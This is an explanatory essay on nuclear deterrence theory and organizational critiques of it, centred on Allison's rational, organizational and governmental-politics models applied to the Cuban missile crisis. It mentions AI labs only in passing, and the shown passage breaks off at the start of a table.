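# Organizations, accidents and the limits of treating states and AI labs as single rational actors

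## What does deterrence theory assume about a state?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening severe retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it throughout the Cold War, and nuclear-armed states still do. Rational deterrence theory, the standard explanation of how it works, holds that a state will not attack when it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh the gains from attacking. The theory treats each state as a single decision-maker who weighs those harms and gains. From the late 1960s, several American scholars objected that no such decision-maker controls a nuclear arsenal. Large organizations watch the radar screens, guard the warheads and pass on the orders, and their routines, accidents and internal quarrels might cause a war that no leader wanted. Much writing on AI strategy also treats governments and AI companies as single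 calculating actors, so the objection may apply there too.

### A balance that holds whoever strikes first

Deterrence theory took shape in the 1950s. Knopf (2013), in *Rationality, Culture and Deterrence*, gives three reasons why its founders reasoned from an imaginary rational opponent. No war between nuclear powers had happened, the Soviet government hid its decision-making, and game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices) was becoming popular.

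The economist Thomas Schelling, who gave deterrence theory its best-known form, defined deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as influencing another party's choices by shaping its expectations of how one will respond. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz distinguished deterrence from defense in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that a fortress dissuades an attacker by making conquest difficult, whereas a deterrent does so by making the aftermath terrible and may not protect its owner at all.

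To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing one. Owning bombs is not enough, because a sensible attacker will aim at the bombs first. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, argued this against journalists who thought a handful of weapons would do. One had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that even a dispersed and heavily sheltered bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it.

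Schelling called the balance between two nuclear powers stable only when a first strike by either side cannot destroy the other's ability to strike back. He contrasted this with a gunfight in a Western, where either man can kill the other but whoever draws first lives. Each therefore has a reason to draw early and to suspect that the other will too. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

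One odd conclusion is that larger arsenals on both sides can make a first strike harder. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country owns 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a little over 200 to cut the survivors below 100. Against 400 the attacker needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. The theory also holds that each side is restrained by the threat to its own cities. Schelling therefore thought Americans might do well to hope that nobody, including their own navy, would learn to find missile submarines, since a Soviet leadership sure it could retaliate has less reason to shoot early.

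Schelling also saw that fear could upset the balance even if neither side wanted war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he looked for a model in which two rational players, each aware of the predicament, still fall victim to their expectations of each other. Even this account of unwanted war assumes that each side is a single rational decision-maker.

### "Unitary" and "rational" are separate claims

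Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, noticed that this way of thinking was widespread. When historians, strategists or newspaper readers try to explain a government's action, they look for a goal that would make it a reasonable choice. Allison (1968) argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that this treats governments as "unitary, rational agents."

The two adjectives assert different things. A unitary state has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would lead to. A rational state picks the option it expects to serve its goals best. A dictator who controls everything and misjudges everything would fit "unitary" and fail "rational." A cabinet of clear-headed ministers who want different things would fail in the opposite way, and their good sense as individuals would not repair the failure. Say that three ministers vote on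 whether to attack, blockade or wait. One ranks the options in that order, another prefers blockade, then waiting, then attack, and a third prefers waiting, then attack, then blockade. A majority then favors attack over blockade, blockade over waiting, and waiting over attack. Each minister has a consistent ranking and the cabinet has none. (The example is a version of a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.)

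Schelling did not offer either assumption as a description of real governments. He called rational behavior a productive premise for generating theory, and left open whether the results would approximate reality or caricature it. Among the forms of "irrationality" he listed collective decisions by people whose organizations and communications "do not cause them to act like a single entity." His examples of irrationality included the radar operators at Pearl Harbor. The critics therefore took up a problem that Schelling had already recognized, and asked how much of the danger it accounted for.

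Waltz dropped most of what "rational" usually means. He argued that deterrence requires only that rulers shrink from catastrophic risk, not that they make intricate calculations. Even rulers whom Westerners called irrational, such as Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, grew cautious, he argued, once punishment threatened their hold on power. This is a strong answer to worries about mad dictators, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that the state is unitary, because a ruler's fear of catastrophe prevents a war only if the ruler's choice determines whether the weapons fire.

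### The arithmetic of a small risk

A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let B be what a state gains from an attack that goes unpunished, C what it loses if the victim retaliates, r the probability of retaliation, and V the value of not attacking. The state attacks only if

(1 − r)B − rC > V

The left side is the expected value of attacking, which is the gain times the probability of escaping punishment, minus the loss times the probability of punishment. If B = 10, C = 1,000 and V = 0, attacking is the better choice only when 10 > 1,010r, or when r is below about 0.0099, so a 1% risk of retaliation is enough to deter. In general, the threshold for r is (B − V)/(B + C), and a few invented cases show how it changes.

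| Case | B | C | V | Risk that just deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Retaliation ten times worse | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| A prize ten times larger | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 9.1% |
| An unbearable status quo | 10 | 1,000 | −100 | 10.9% |
| Conventional war, where C is the cost of defeat | 10 | 15 | 0 | 40% |

The bottom row contains most of Waltz's case. Before 1945, governments could gamble on war because defeat would be distant and limited, and they often misjudged their chances. With nuclear weapons the loss is so large that it hardly matters whether a government expects to lose two cities or ten. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary in the 1960s, defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of its people and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz thought such figures absurdly high and asked whether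 Libya would try to destroy Israel's weapons at the risk of two surviving bombs falling on Tripoli and Benghazi. A would-be attacker also cannot be certain of destroying every weapon in a first strike. In 1962, by his account, the US Tactical Air Command could promise to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but not all of them. Waltz still held this view in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), which listed the idea that nuclear deterrence is "highly problematic" among the beliefs that had given the weapons a bad name.

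The row with the unbearable status quo shows that deterrence can fail on the theory's own terms. Knopf points out that a state may attack even though it believes the threat against it, if it finds peace bad enough. He gives Egypt in 1973 as a possible example. Its president, Anwar Sadat, expected to lose a war with Israel but preferred that to going on without the Sinai.

Wohlstetter reasoned in the same way as Waltz but concluded that deterrence was hard, because he doubted that r was even close to 1%. A retaliatory force first has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. Then it must survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses and destroy its targets. If a force had an independent 40% chance at each of those last five steps, it would retaliate successfully about 1% of the time, just enough to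 meet the threshold in the table's top row. Wohlstetter would reply that the chances are not independent, since the attacker picks the moment and can plan against the weakest step. But Waltz has the stronger argument about deliberate attack between the superpowers once both had many warheads on submarines at sea, because their chance of retaliating was no longer as low as one in a million.

Deterrence theory has trouble explaining why a rational government would retaliate after losing its cities, since it would gain nothing by destroying the enemy's. The political scientist Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, objects that classical theorists need players to be rational when others deter them but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which nobody has to promise a suicidal choice because events might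 slip out of control anyway. Waltz agreed that uncertainty about the response is enough to deter. It may well be, but then some loss of control is part of what keeps the peace.

### What the letter r hides

A single letter in the inequality stands for the work of thousands of people. Radar and satellite crews have to detect an attack and tell it apart from a false alarm caused by geese or a faulty chip. Somebody with the authority to order retaliation has to be alive and reachable by telephone. The order has to reach the launch crews, who have to recognize it as genuine and obey it. Specialists use the term "command and control" for these people, procedures, sensors and communications.

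Weakness here does not by itself defeat Waltz's argument, since a would-be attacker who cannot rule out a 1% risk of retaliation still has reason not to attack. More importantly, the inequality covers only a state that decides to attack. It leaves out missiles that a crew launches on a false alarm or an officer fires without permission. Either kind of launch could start a war even if retaliation were certain. Some measures that raise r, such as keeping forces on higher alert or letting more officers fire, may also make these launches more likely.

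Waltz required that a deterrent force be able to survive an attack, that its survival not depend on firing early in response to alarms that may be false, and that its weapons resist accidental and unauthorized use. He expected nuclear states to meet all these conditions because they "have every incentive to do so." *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) reports that classical theorists saw accidental war as the gravest remaining threat to peace because they thought deliberate nuclear war so improbable. Deterrence theorists and their critics both accept that accidents could happen, but they disagree about whether a strong national interest in preventing accidents makes organizations good at preventing them.

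### Why organizations do not optimize

The critics took their answer from organization theory, which began as the study of offices and business firms. In the 1940s and 1950s Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that people in organizations intend to be rational but lack the time, information and computing power to find the best course. He called this bounded rationality. One consequence is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In *Organizations* (1958), Simon and James March compared it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, rather than the sharpest one.

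The same limits lead organizations to adopt standard operating procedures, fixed rules that let many people act together without each having to reason through every case from the beginning. An air force could not operate without these rules, but they also mean that in a crisis its members will tend to do what they have rehearsed, whether or not it fits the situation.

Richard Cyert and March added conflict to this account in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that a company is a coalition whose departments want different things, and that it often copes by attending to their goals one at a time without ever reconciling them. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that such conflict, including the common quarrels between sales and production, came more from the way organizations divide their work than from the characters of the people in them.

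Scott Sagan's chapter *More Will Be Worse*, which grew out of a 1994 article, applied these ideas to nuclear forces. Weapon crews, field units, headquarters and rival services have their own interests, and a service that skillfully protects its budget and independence may not serve the military as a whole or the country. Sagan also stressed goal displacement, in which an organization focuses on a narrow measure of success and loses sight of the purpose behind it. If commanders judge a bomber wing by how fast its planes take off, for instance, the wing might come to treat safety checks as a nuisance.

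Three writers did most to use this material to challenge the idea of the state as a single calculating actor. Allison analyzed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in a 1968 paper and the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*, comparing the rational model with one based on organizational routines and another based on bargaining among officials. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for US Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s before he became a scholar and wrote about command systems in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) and *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, published *The Limits of Safety*, a study of accidents in the US nuclear force, in 1993 and later had a long debate with Waltz over the spread of nuclear weapons.

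Their critique is easy to confuse with a psychological one that developed at the same time. In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, Lebow and Stein (1989) used case studies to argue that leaders sometimes calculate as the theory expects and then act against its predictions, and that the gain-seeking gambler deterrence theorists imagine is fairly rare. Their argument is mainly about leaders' minds, though they also reject the assumption that leaders act free of domestic constraints. Sagan distinguished his own view from theirs, but he described the psychologists as worried about leaders who lack the intelligence or emotional stability for deterrence. That understates their case, since much of their evidence concerns ordinary biases in ordinary people.

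Still, the two critiques call for different remedies. If the problem is a leader's perceptions, better advice or a different leader might fix it. But having a calm, well-informed president would not repair a radar crew's faulty computer or help a launch officer tell whether an order is real.

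## How did Allison explain what governments do?

Suppose someone watches a game of chess on a screen that shows the moves but not the players. They would naturally assume that one person is moving the pieces and trying to win. After a few games, however, they might begin to suspect that a loose alliance of organizations controls the pieces, with each organization moving its own set by a fixed routine. For example, the king's rook, bishop and pawns might repeatedly attack according to the same plan. Or the moves might suggest that several people with different goals share control of the pieces and bargain over each turn. For example, Black might lose a knight and gain nothing except that the black rook becomes the main guard of its side of the board.

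Allison used this image to introduce three models of how governments act. Model I, which he called the rational policy model, corresponds to the lone player and is the unitary rational actor that deterrence theorists assume. Model II, the organizational process model, corresponds to the alliance with its routines. Model III, the governmental politics model, which he first called "bureaucratic politics," corresponds to the group that bargains. He followed the 1968 paper with a shorter article in 1969 and revised the 1971 book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, credited the book with enormous influence on the study and teaching of foreign policy but thought its models needed substantial reformulation.

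### One player with a plan

An analyst who uses the rational model takes a nation's choice as the unit of analysis and treats whatever its officials do about a strategic problem as the nation's solution. The analyst assumes that if a nation did something, it must have had a goal that the action served, and reasons backward from the action to that goal. Schelling called this "vicarious problem solving" because the analyst takes the nation's place and works out what would have made the action sensible.

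Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two Soviet specialists at RAND, used this method to explain why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962. They considered the goals that Moscow might have had and checked each against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because a probe would not have required intermediate-range missiles. These cost more and were easier to spot than the medium-range missiles that the Soviets also sent.

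The method has difficulty explaining a government's actions when they seem inconsistent. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson called it a paradox that the Soviet Union was building a system to shoot down incoming missiles just as its relations with the United States were improving. Allison replied that this is puzzling only if one sees both policies as the choices of one consistent actor. The PVO, the Soviet military organization responsible for air defense, had priorities and a budget that allowed it to keep building defenses while other people conducted the diplomacy. If Allison was right, an arms control agreement would require both terms that suited Soviet interests and Soviet leaders willing to interfere with the PVO.

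### Organizations that repeat themselves

In the organizational process model, the unit of analysis is an organization's output. Allison illustrated this with China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. Chinese soldiers fired at American soldiers as members of platoons and companies that followed the army's routines. China's leaders could send them only because the army already had the training, equipment and transport to fight in Korea. Organizations also shape a decision before it reaches the leaders by noticing the problem, supplying the information about it and making the first moves.

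No president or cabinet can attend to everything, so governments divide their problems among departments. In the United States, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department handles military security and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence. A department that has to act also needs some power to decide how. Each part of a problem gets closer attention this way, but leaders give up control over what each department notices and how it responds.

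Each department then develops parochial priorities, meaning that its members come to see the country's problems in terms of their own job. Allison's main example was the US Air Force. Its officers won promotion through years of distinguished service to its mission, worked mostly with one another and received a lot of information about enemy aircraft, so it was predictable that they would keep asking for new manned bombers. He listed eight outcomes that the Air Force seemed determined to avoid, including a loss of pilots, a smaller share of the military budget and encroachment by the other services on its missions. The list helped him explain why the Air Force protested furiously when President John F. Kennedy's first budget gave it about 4% more money. The protest baffled civilians at the Pentagon, but the budget had also reduced the Air Force's share of military spending.

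An organization needs standard operating procedures to act at all. Allison compared them to the plays of an American football team. The eleven players cannot each do what they think best, and the quarterback has no time to instruct them one by one, so he calls a play that everyone has practiced. Allison and Zelikow (1999), in *Essence of Decision*, added an example of what can happen when an organization has no procedure to follow. On November 9, 1989, the East German government announced new travel rules so confusingly that tens of thousands of people went to the Berlin Wall that night and tried to cross. The border guards had no procedure for such a crowd and could not answer its questions. Forced to choose, they got out of the way rather than shoot people.

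An organization's procedures combine into programs, such as fighting an enemy unit or enforcing a blockade. Its repertoire is the short list of programs it knows how to carry out. Leaders can choose from the list but can do little to redesign a program during a crisis. The list also reflects the situations the organization expected. The Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, and it kept to that scenario even though soldiers in Vietnam were more likely to need support against targets on the ground.

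Leaders still have some influence in this model. They decide which organization will carry out which program and where, and over time they can create new organizations. Allison and Zelikow also listed conditions that make sharp changes more likely, including a large increase in funding, years of underfunding, and a disaster that discredits the old ways. But no leader can steadily control organizations from above. Franklin Roosevelt, whom Allison considered a master at managing government organizations, complained that changing the Navy was like punching a feather bed until he was worn out and then finding it just as it was before.

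From this, Allison derived a rule of inference. The best explanation of what an organization does today is what it did yesterday, and the best prediction of what it will do tomorrow is what it is doing today.

He illustrated the rule with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. By that morning Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had received an official war warning and knew that the Japanese had changed their codes and that their consul in Hawaii was burning papers. Yet the fleet was still in the harbor, no planes were patrolling around the island and nobody was on duty at the warning center. The Navy did on December 7 what it had done on December 6, which was almost exactly what it had done on December 5. Anyone who assumed that the Navy was honest and competent would have predicted otherwise, so a strict believer in the rational model has to explain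 this as either mass incompetence or a conspiracy.

Allison and Zelikow also concluded that when members of an organization are following their established routine, their behavior provides "zero evidence" about what the country's leaders intend. This matters a great deal for deterrence, because governments in a crisis watch each other's forces for signs of what will come next. Suppose a country's bombers take off for an exercise that their commanders scheduled a year earlier. A rival government might see the flight as a threat, but the country's own leaders may not even know about it.

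When the rule correctly predicts "no change", that does not tell us which model is right, because a government with steady aims and steady circumstances would also do today what it did yesterday. The models can be tested against each other in cases where routine and interest favor different actions, as they did at Pearl Harbor. Allison also admitted that his statements about organizations described only tendencies. He compared them to early attempts to generalize about solids, which tend to expand when heated, although some do not.

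### Officials who want different things

In the governmental politics model the leaders disagree, whereas the organizational model can still leave the impression that they are united and doing their best with clumsy organizations. The unit of analysis is a political outcome, meaning the result of bargaining among officials who share power and see different problems. In the United States these officials include the president, the main cabinet secretaries, the director of the CIA and the military chiefs. Their staffs, the permanent officials below them, influential members of Congress and some journalists also take part.

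Allison adopted the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit," meaning that an official's position on an issue can often be guessed from their job. During a dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral testified that the plane was a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the Air Force said it could destroy targets that ground armies might need years to take. Neither view surprised anyone. Officials also bring their own personalities, commitments and debts to a job, so it does not fully determine their views.

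Established channels determine who takes part in a decision and when. Officials also face deadlines and hundreds of other issues, which rewards those who sound certain. Someone who thinks the arguments are balanced 51 to 49 has to pick a side and argue for it forcefully, because colleagues who feel sure will otherwise prevail. Sometimes one group wins outright. More often, people push for different things and end up with a result that none of them wanted. Sometimes they blunder because they misunderstand each other or recognize an issue too late.

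An analyst who uses this model infers that a nation's action resulted from bargaining within its government. The bargaining is hard to reconstruct because officials rarely write it down, each knows only part of the story, and their memories soon change. Allison thought an analyst needed to interview many participants while their memories were fresh, which outsiders can seldom do, especially with a hostile and secretive government.

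### What makes a nuclear attack more likely?

Allison used each model to derive propositions about deterrence. The table compares those of the rational and organizational models.

| | Rational model | Organizational process model |
|---|---|---|
| What an attack is | A nation's choice, made because it expects to gain | The firing of rockets by members of a missile unit |
| What mainly affects its probability | Whether each side could retaliate after a first strike | Launch controls, alert procedures, available options, and the training and deployment of forces |
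| Accidental firing | Less likely to grow into a full nuclear exchange if both sides have second-strike capability | More or less likely depending on how forces go on alert |
| What to find out about an enemy | Its goals, its weapons and how vulnerable they are | Who can launch, under what rules, and what its forces have practiced |

The rational propositions follow from deterrence theorists' reasoning about costs and probabilities. Allison added that a stable nuclear balance makes limited war more likely. Each side can expect the other not to answer a small attack with nuclear weapons, since doing so would ruin both.

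Using the organizational model, Allison claimed that the probability of a nuclear attack depends more on organizational factors than on the nuclear balance. One factor is the control system, the physical devices and procedures that determine who can launch a weapon and when. Another is how forces go on alert, which affects both the risk of an accidental firing and the momentum toward war. The options the armed forces have prepared and the training and position of the troops also matter. Allison thought war was more likely to start with fighting over Berlin than in most other ways. He therefore considered the nuclear equipment and training of Soviet troops in East Germany as important as the nuclear balance.

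Allison's historical example was Russia in 1914. Tsar Nicholas II faced a crisis with Austria-Hungary, and a partial mobilization might have let him threaten it without threatening Germany. But according to Allison, the Russian army could only mobilize fully or not at all. Full mobilization set off processes that the tsar did not understand, and Germany's war plan depended on moving before the Russian army was ready. Allison wrote that if the tsar had understood what his order would trigger, he would have known that he had chosen war.

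A defender of the rational model could accept all of this and fairly reply that the tsar still chose, though from a short list and with poor information. But an analyst would have needed to know the Russian army's plans to work out what was on that list. Deterrence theorists normally infer a government's options from the strategic problem it faces, and anyone who did that for Russia in 1914 would have wrongly included partial mobilization.

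Allison did not measure how sensitive the probability of war is to either set of factors, so his ranking of them is a judgment. His 1969 article made an exception for the case in which the Soviet Union could disarm the United States in a single blow, where the balance would matter a great deal. Outside that case, deterrence theory gives the ranking some support. Deterrence theorists such as Waltz argued that a deliberate attack on a well-armed nuclear power was extremely improbable, and the better deterrence works, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from organizations. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly probability of a deliberate attack is 0.01% and that of a war through accident or confusion is 0.1%. A better balance that halved the first risk would lower the total from 0.11% to 0.105%, while better procedures that halved the second would lower it to 0.06%.

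The governmental politics model led Allison to ask which officials could order an attack and whether any of them could solve a problem of his own by doing so. The argument that nations do not commit suicide did not reassure him. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had predicted six months to a year of victories against the United States and Britain and said that he had no confidence of winning a longer war. Allison was more hopeful about the American president and the Soviet leader. Each lives with responsibility for a nuclear holocaust, and Allison thought that each might understand the other's position better than his own colleagues did.

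### The flight that found the missiles

In the summer and fall of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on October 16 and spent most of a week discussing them privately with a group of advisers known as the ExCom. He announced a naval blockade on October 22, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Allison reported that Kennedy later put the chance of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even." The crisis should have suited the rational model, since a small group of people faced an overwhelming threat and had time to think. Allison chose it partly for that reason, because if routines and bargaining mattered here, they would probably matter elsewhere.

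The rational model gives a simple account of the American decision, in which the United States compared its options and chose the best one. The ExCom considered doing nothing, applying diplomatic pressure, approaching the Cuban leader Fidel Castro in secret, invading, bombing the missiles and blockading the island. The blockade was firmer than inaction and less rash than an attack. It left the next move to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. Any clash would take place at sea in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was far stronger. The blockade also left Kennedy free to do more later.

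That account starts with the discovery of the missiles, which Allison thought needed its own explanation. The proof came on October 14, when a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites. Its camera could pick out the painted lines in a parking lot from fourteen miles up. No U-2 had flown over the western end of Cuba since September 5, and on September 19 America's most senior intelligence board had concluded that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles to Cuba.

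Someone who thinks of the government as a single mind will ask why it ignored the evidence. Critics at the time gave exactly this kind of answer, and said that the intelligence agencies had been blinded by their preconceptions or had explained away facts to save a theory. Allison asked instead where each piece of evidence was on September 19:

- Shipping analysts had noticed that two Soviet lumber ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, which meant that their cargo was bulky and light. They reported this. But they also knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships, so its use of lumber ships did not strike them as strange.
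- Castro's private pilot, after a night of drinking, had boasted that Cuba had atomic weapons. This report was in Florida, among thousands of others from refugees that the CIA had yet to check. Most such reports were worthless. The CIA's file of reports about missiles in Cuba for 1959 alone was five inches thick, and the Soviet Union had sent Cuba no arms at all by then.
- A CIA agent in Cuba had seen the rear of a long-range missile on September 12. Messages from agents usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived on September 21, two days after the board had met.

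The western end of the island went unphotographed for a similar reason. On September 9, China shot down a U-2 flown by Chinese Nationalist forces. American officials feared that losing another would cause an international outcry and end the flights. The committee that approved U-2 missions therefore told pilots to stay near the edge of Cuba and concentrate on the east, because antiaircraft missiles in the west were almost ready to fire. This sensible precaution kept the planes away from where the Soviets were installing the ballistic missiles.

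By early October the agent's report had arrived, and an intelligence officer had noticed that the antiaircraft sites in western Cuba formed the same trapezoid as those guarding long-range missiles in the Soviet Union. On October 4 the committee decided to send a U-2 over the area, but the flight took place ten days later. A rational government that suspected a mortal threat would not wait ten days to look, so an analyst using the rational-actor model might conclude that the suspicion had been weak, or that the president had preferred not to know.

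In Allison's account, officials spent those days arguing over which aircraft to use and who should fly it. The State Department wanted something less provocative, such as drones. The Defense Department argued that if the Cubans might shoot down the plane, its pilot should be a uniformed officer, so the Air Force should take over the flights. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence operation and that its own U-2s were better at evading antiaircraft missiles. The Air Force won. Its first attempt apparently failed when the engine lost power, and its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. (Allison and Zelikow later blamed the weather for the final days of delay.) The Air Force and the CIA had long been fighting over control of U-2 intelligence, and neither wanted to yield, even in a quarrel that looks absurd in hindsight.

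Bargaining among officials also played a part. Republicans were attacking Kennedy over Cuba before the November elections, and he had publicly denied that the Soviets had put offensive weapons there. The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected otherwise and had told Kennedy so in August, but got a cold response. McCone then left for a month's honeymoon on the French Riviera, and in September he sent his deputy four telegrams about his suspicions. The deputy knew how Kennedy had reacted and was reluctant to share them outside the agency.

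The timing determined how long Kennedy had to think. He said afterward that his government would probably have chosen less prudently if the photographs had come a week later.

### The air strike that nobody had planned

Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike, which would destroy the missiles and little else. They dropped the idea partly because a surprise attack reminded them of Pearl Harbor and partly because the Air Force said it could not guarantee success. As late as October 21, Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, the head of the Tactical Air Command, whether such a strike would work. Sweeney said the most he could promise was to destroy 90% of the missiles.

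In the rational model, the United States rejected a limited strike because it estimated that some missiles would survive and judged the risk too great. Allison found that nobody had examined the limited strike in detail during the first week of the crisis. The ExCom had asked the Air Force for a plan. The Air Force already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, and the plan it produced reflected its own idea of success. It involved bombing every missile site, storage depot and airport in Cuba and, as a favor to the Navy, the artillery opposite the US naval base at Guantánamo. The attack would take as many as 500 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), and its size bewildered the ExCom.

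The Air Force had ruled out a smaller, surgical strike because the manuals of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, classified the Soviet missiles as "mobile." If the crews could drive them away, the bombers would have to hit a much wider area. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. The missiles were reclassified as "movable," and the surgical strike went on the list of options. Allison therefore called Sweeney's answer false, though he and Zelikow later described much more careful planning behind it.

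This bears on Waltz's argument that such uncertainty is enough to deter an attacker, for which he cited the same figure of 90%. Kennedy was held back, but if Allison's original account is right, a word in a manual was part of the reason. The mistake may well have made war less likely that week, so the organizational model need not mean that routines always add to the danger. But it does imply that a leader's estimate of the risk depends on how his organizations produce it, and an error in the opposite direction could have made a first strike look safe.

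### Who ran the blockade?

Kennedy wanted the blockade to move slowly enough for Khrushchev to think. The Navy had a detailed plan for the blockade and wanted to carry it out without interference from politicians. On October 23 the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time before the first encounter. According to the published accounts, Kennedy agreed at once and overruled the Navy's objections.

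If those accounts were correct, Kennedy was using the line's position to send Khrushchev a message, as the rational model assumes. But Allison doubted that the Navy had moved its ships. He noted that sailors from the destroyer *John R. Pierce* boarded a freighter called the *Marcula* at 7:50 on the morning of October 26, about 180 miles northeast of Nassau. The freighter had been trailed since about 10:30 the previous evening. At 10 to 20 knots, it would have covered roughly 90 to 190 nautical miles in that time. Allison inferred that the destroyer must have been waiting on the Navy's original line, which ran 500 miles out from the eastern tip of Cuba.

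Allison's second clue was a Soviet tanker that a crowd in Havana welcomed on October 26 for "running the blockade." Photographs show the name *Vinnitsa* on its side. The US government maintained that the first tanker to pass through the blockade was the *Bucharest*, which the Navy had hailed on the morning of October 25. But a tanker could not have reached Havana from the blockade line in a day, so the ship in Havana could not have been the *Bucharest*. Allison concluded that the Navy had probably kept its line where it was, and that Kennedy had gained his extra time by letting one or more ships through.

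Allison inferred this from a few times and distances, and he admitted that it was partly speculation. If he was right, Khrushchev had good reason to be confused. He would have seen American destroyers take up positions far out at sea and then let a Soviet tanker sail past. He might have read this as hesitation or as a carefully designed gesture, when it resulted from the president and the navy each getting half of what they wanted.

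On October 24, the Soviet cargo ships heading for the blockade line stopped. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, took this to mean that Khrushchev had "just blinked." The Navy thought the ships might be waiting for submarines to escort them. Kennedy worried that the Navy would blunder into a fight, and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, went to the Navy's command center to find out what it planned to do. He asked Admiral George Anderson, the Navy's most senior officer, which ship would make the first interception, whether it had Russian speakers on board, and what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved a manual of naval regulations at him and said it was all in there. McNamara said he didn't care what John Paul Jones, the naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done; he wanted to know what Anderson was going to do now. Anderson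 ended the conversation by suggesting that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

Both men had a point. Anderson's sailors could not have coordinated such a large operation, which Allison and Zelikow later praised as a "virtuoso organizational performance," without rules they had learned in advance. But the manual's writers had been thinking about how to stop ships, while McNamara was thinking about how to avoid a nuclear war. Things could also go wrong outside the blockade, and Sagan later found false warnings and dangerous incidents with nuclear weapons during the same crisis.

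### How the three models fit together

Allison thought the governmental politics model was best at explaining the choice of a blockade, as opposed to the way the Navy ran it. Kennedy's advisers looked at the same photographs and saw different problems. McNamara at first thought the missiles made little difference, because "a missile is a missile" wherever it comes from. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Kennedy was furious that Khrushchev had lied to him, and he wanted to bomb the sites. His brother Robert, the attorney general, passed a note comparing himself to Hideki Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, planning Pearl Harbor.

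McNamara soon realized that the president would insist on a strong response, and proposed the blockade as an alternative to bombing. Robert Kennedy and the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, joined him. These were the advisers the president trusted most, while the supporters of an air strike included people he trusted less. The Air Force's discouraging estimate then gave the blockade's supporters their strongest argument. Allison thought that if any one of these circumstances had been absent, the result might have been an air strike. If the crisis had come in April 1961, he argued, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have been in the room, the military chiefs would have had more influence, and the United States would probably have bombed Cuba.

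Allison wanted to keep the rational model. American interests and military strength made some forceful reaction likely once Kennedy knew about the missiles, and an analyst could work that out without knowing how any manual classified the missiles. The other two models help explain why the reaction was a blockade and why it came when it did. Allison expected the organizational model to work best for the routine execution of policy, and the governmental politics model where leaders had many options and disagreed strongly. He had no theory that combined all three, and he suspected there might never be one.

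Allison did use his models to make a prediction. In 1968 the United States was bombing North Vietnam, and he asked when the North Vietnamese would surrender. Under the rational model, they would give up once the costs of fighting exceeded the benefits, so more bombing should make surrender more likely. But Allison had looked at five earlier surrenders, and none of them came at that point. Armies tend to send their governments optimistic reports, and officials who have staked their careers on a war rarely decide that it is lost. He therefore predicted that North Vietnam would surrender only when people who already opposed the war gained power in Hanoi, and that bombing might delay this as easily as hasten it. The forecast was never tested, because American troops left in 1973 and North Vietnam won the war two years later.

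## Do Allison's models survive scrutiny?

Political scientists began criticizing Allison's logic within a year of his book. Historians took longer, because the best evidence about the crisis was still secret. Kennedy had recorded many of the ExCom's meetings without telling most of the participants, and the Soviet records stayed closed until the end of the Cold War.

### Two models in one box

Bendor and Hammond started by asking what each model assumes. They sorted models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several decision-makers share the same goals, and whether the decision-makers are perfectly rational. This gives six categories, each of which splits in two depending on whether the decision-makers have complete information.

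| | Perfectly rational | Imperfectly rational |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | Box 1: Model I | Box 2 |
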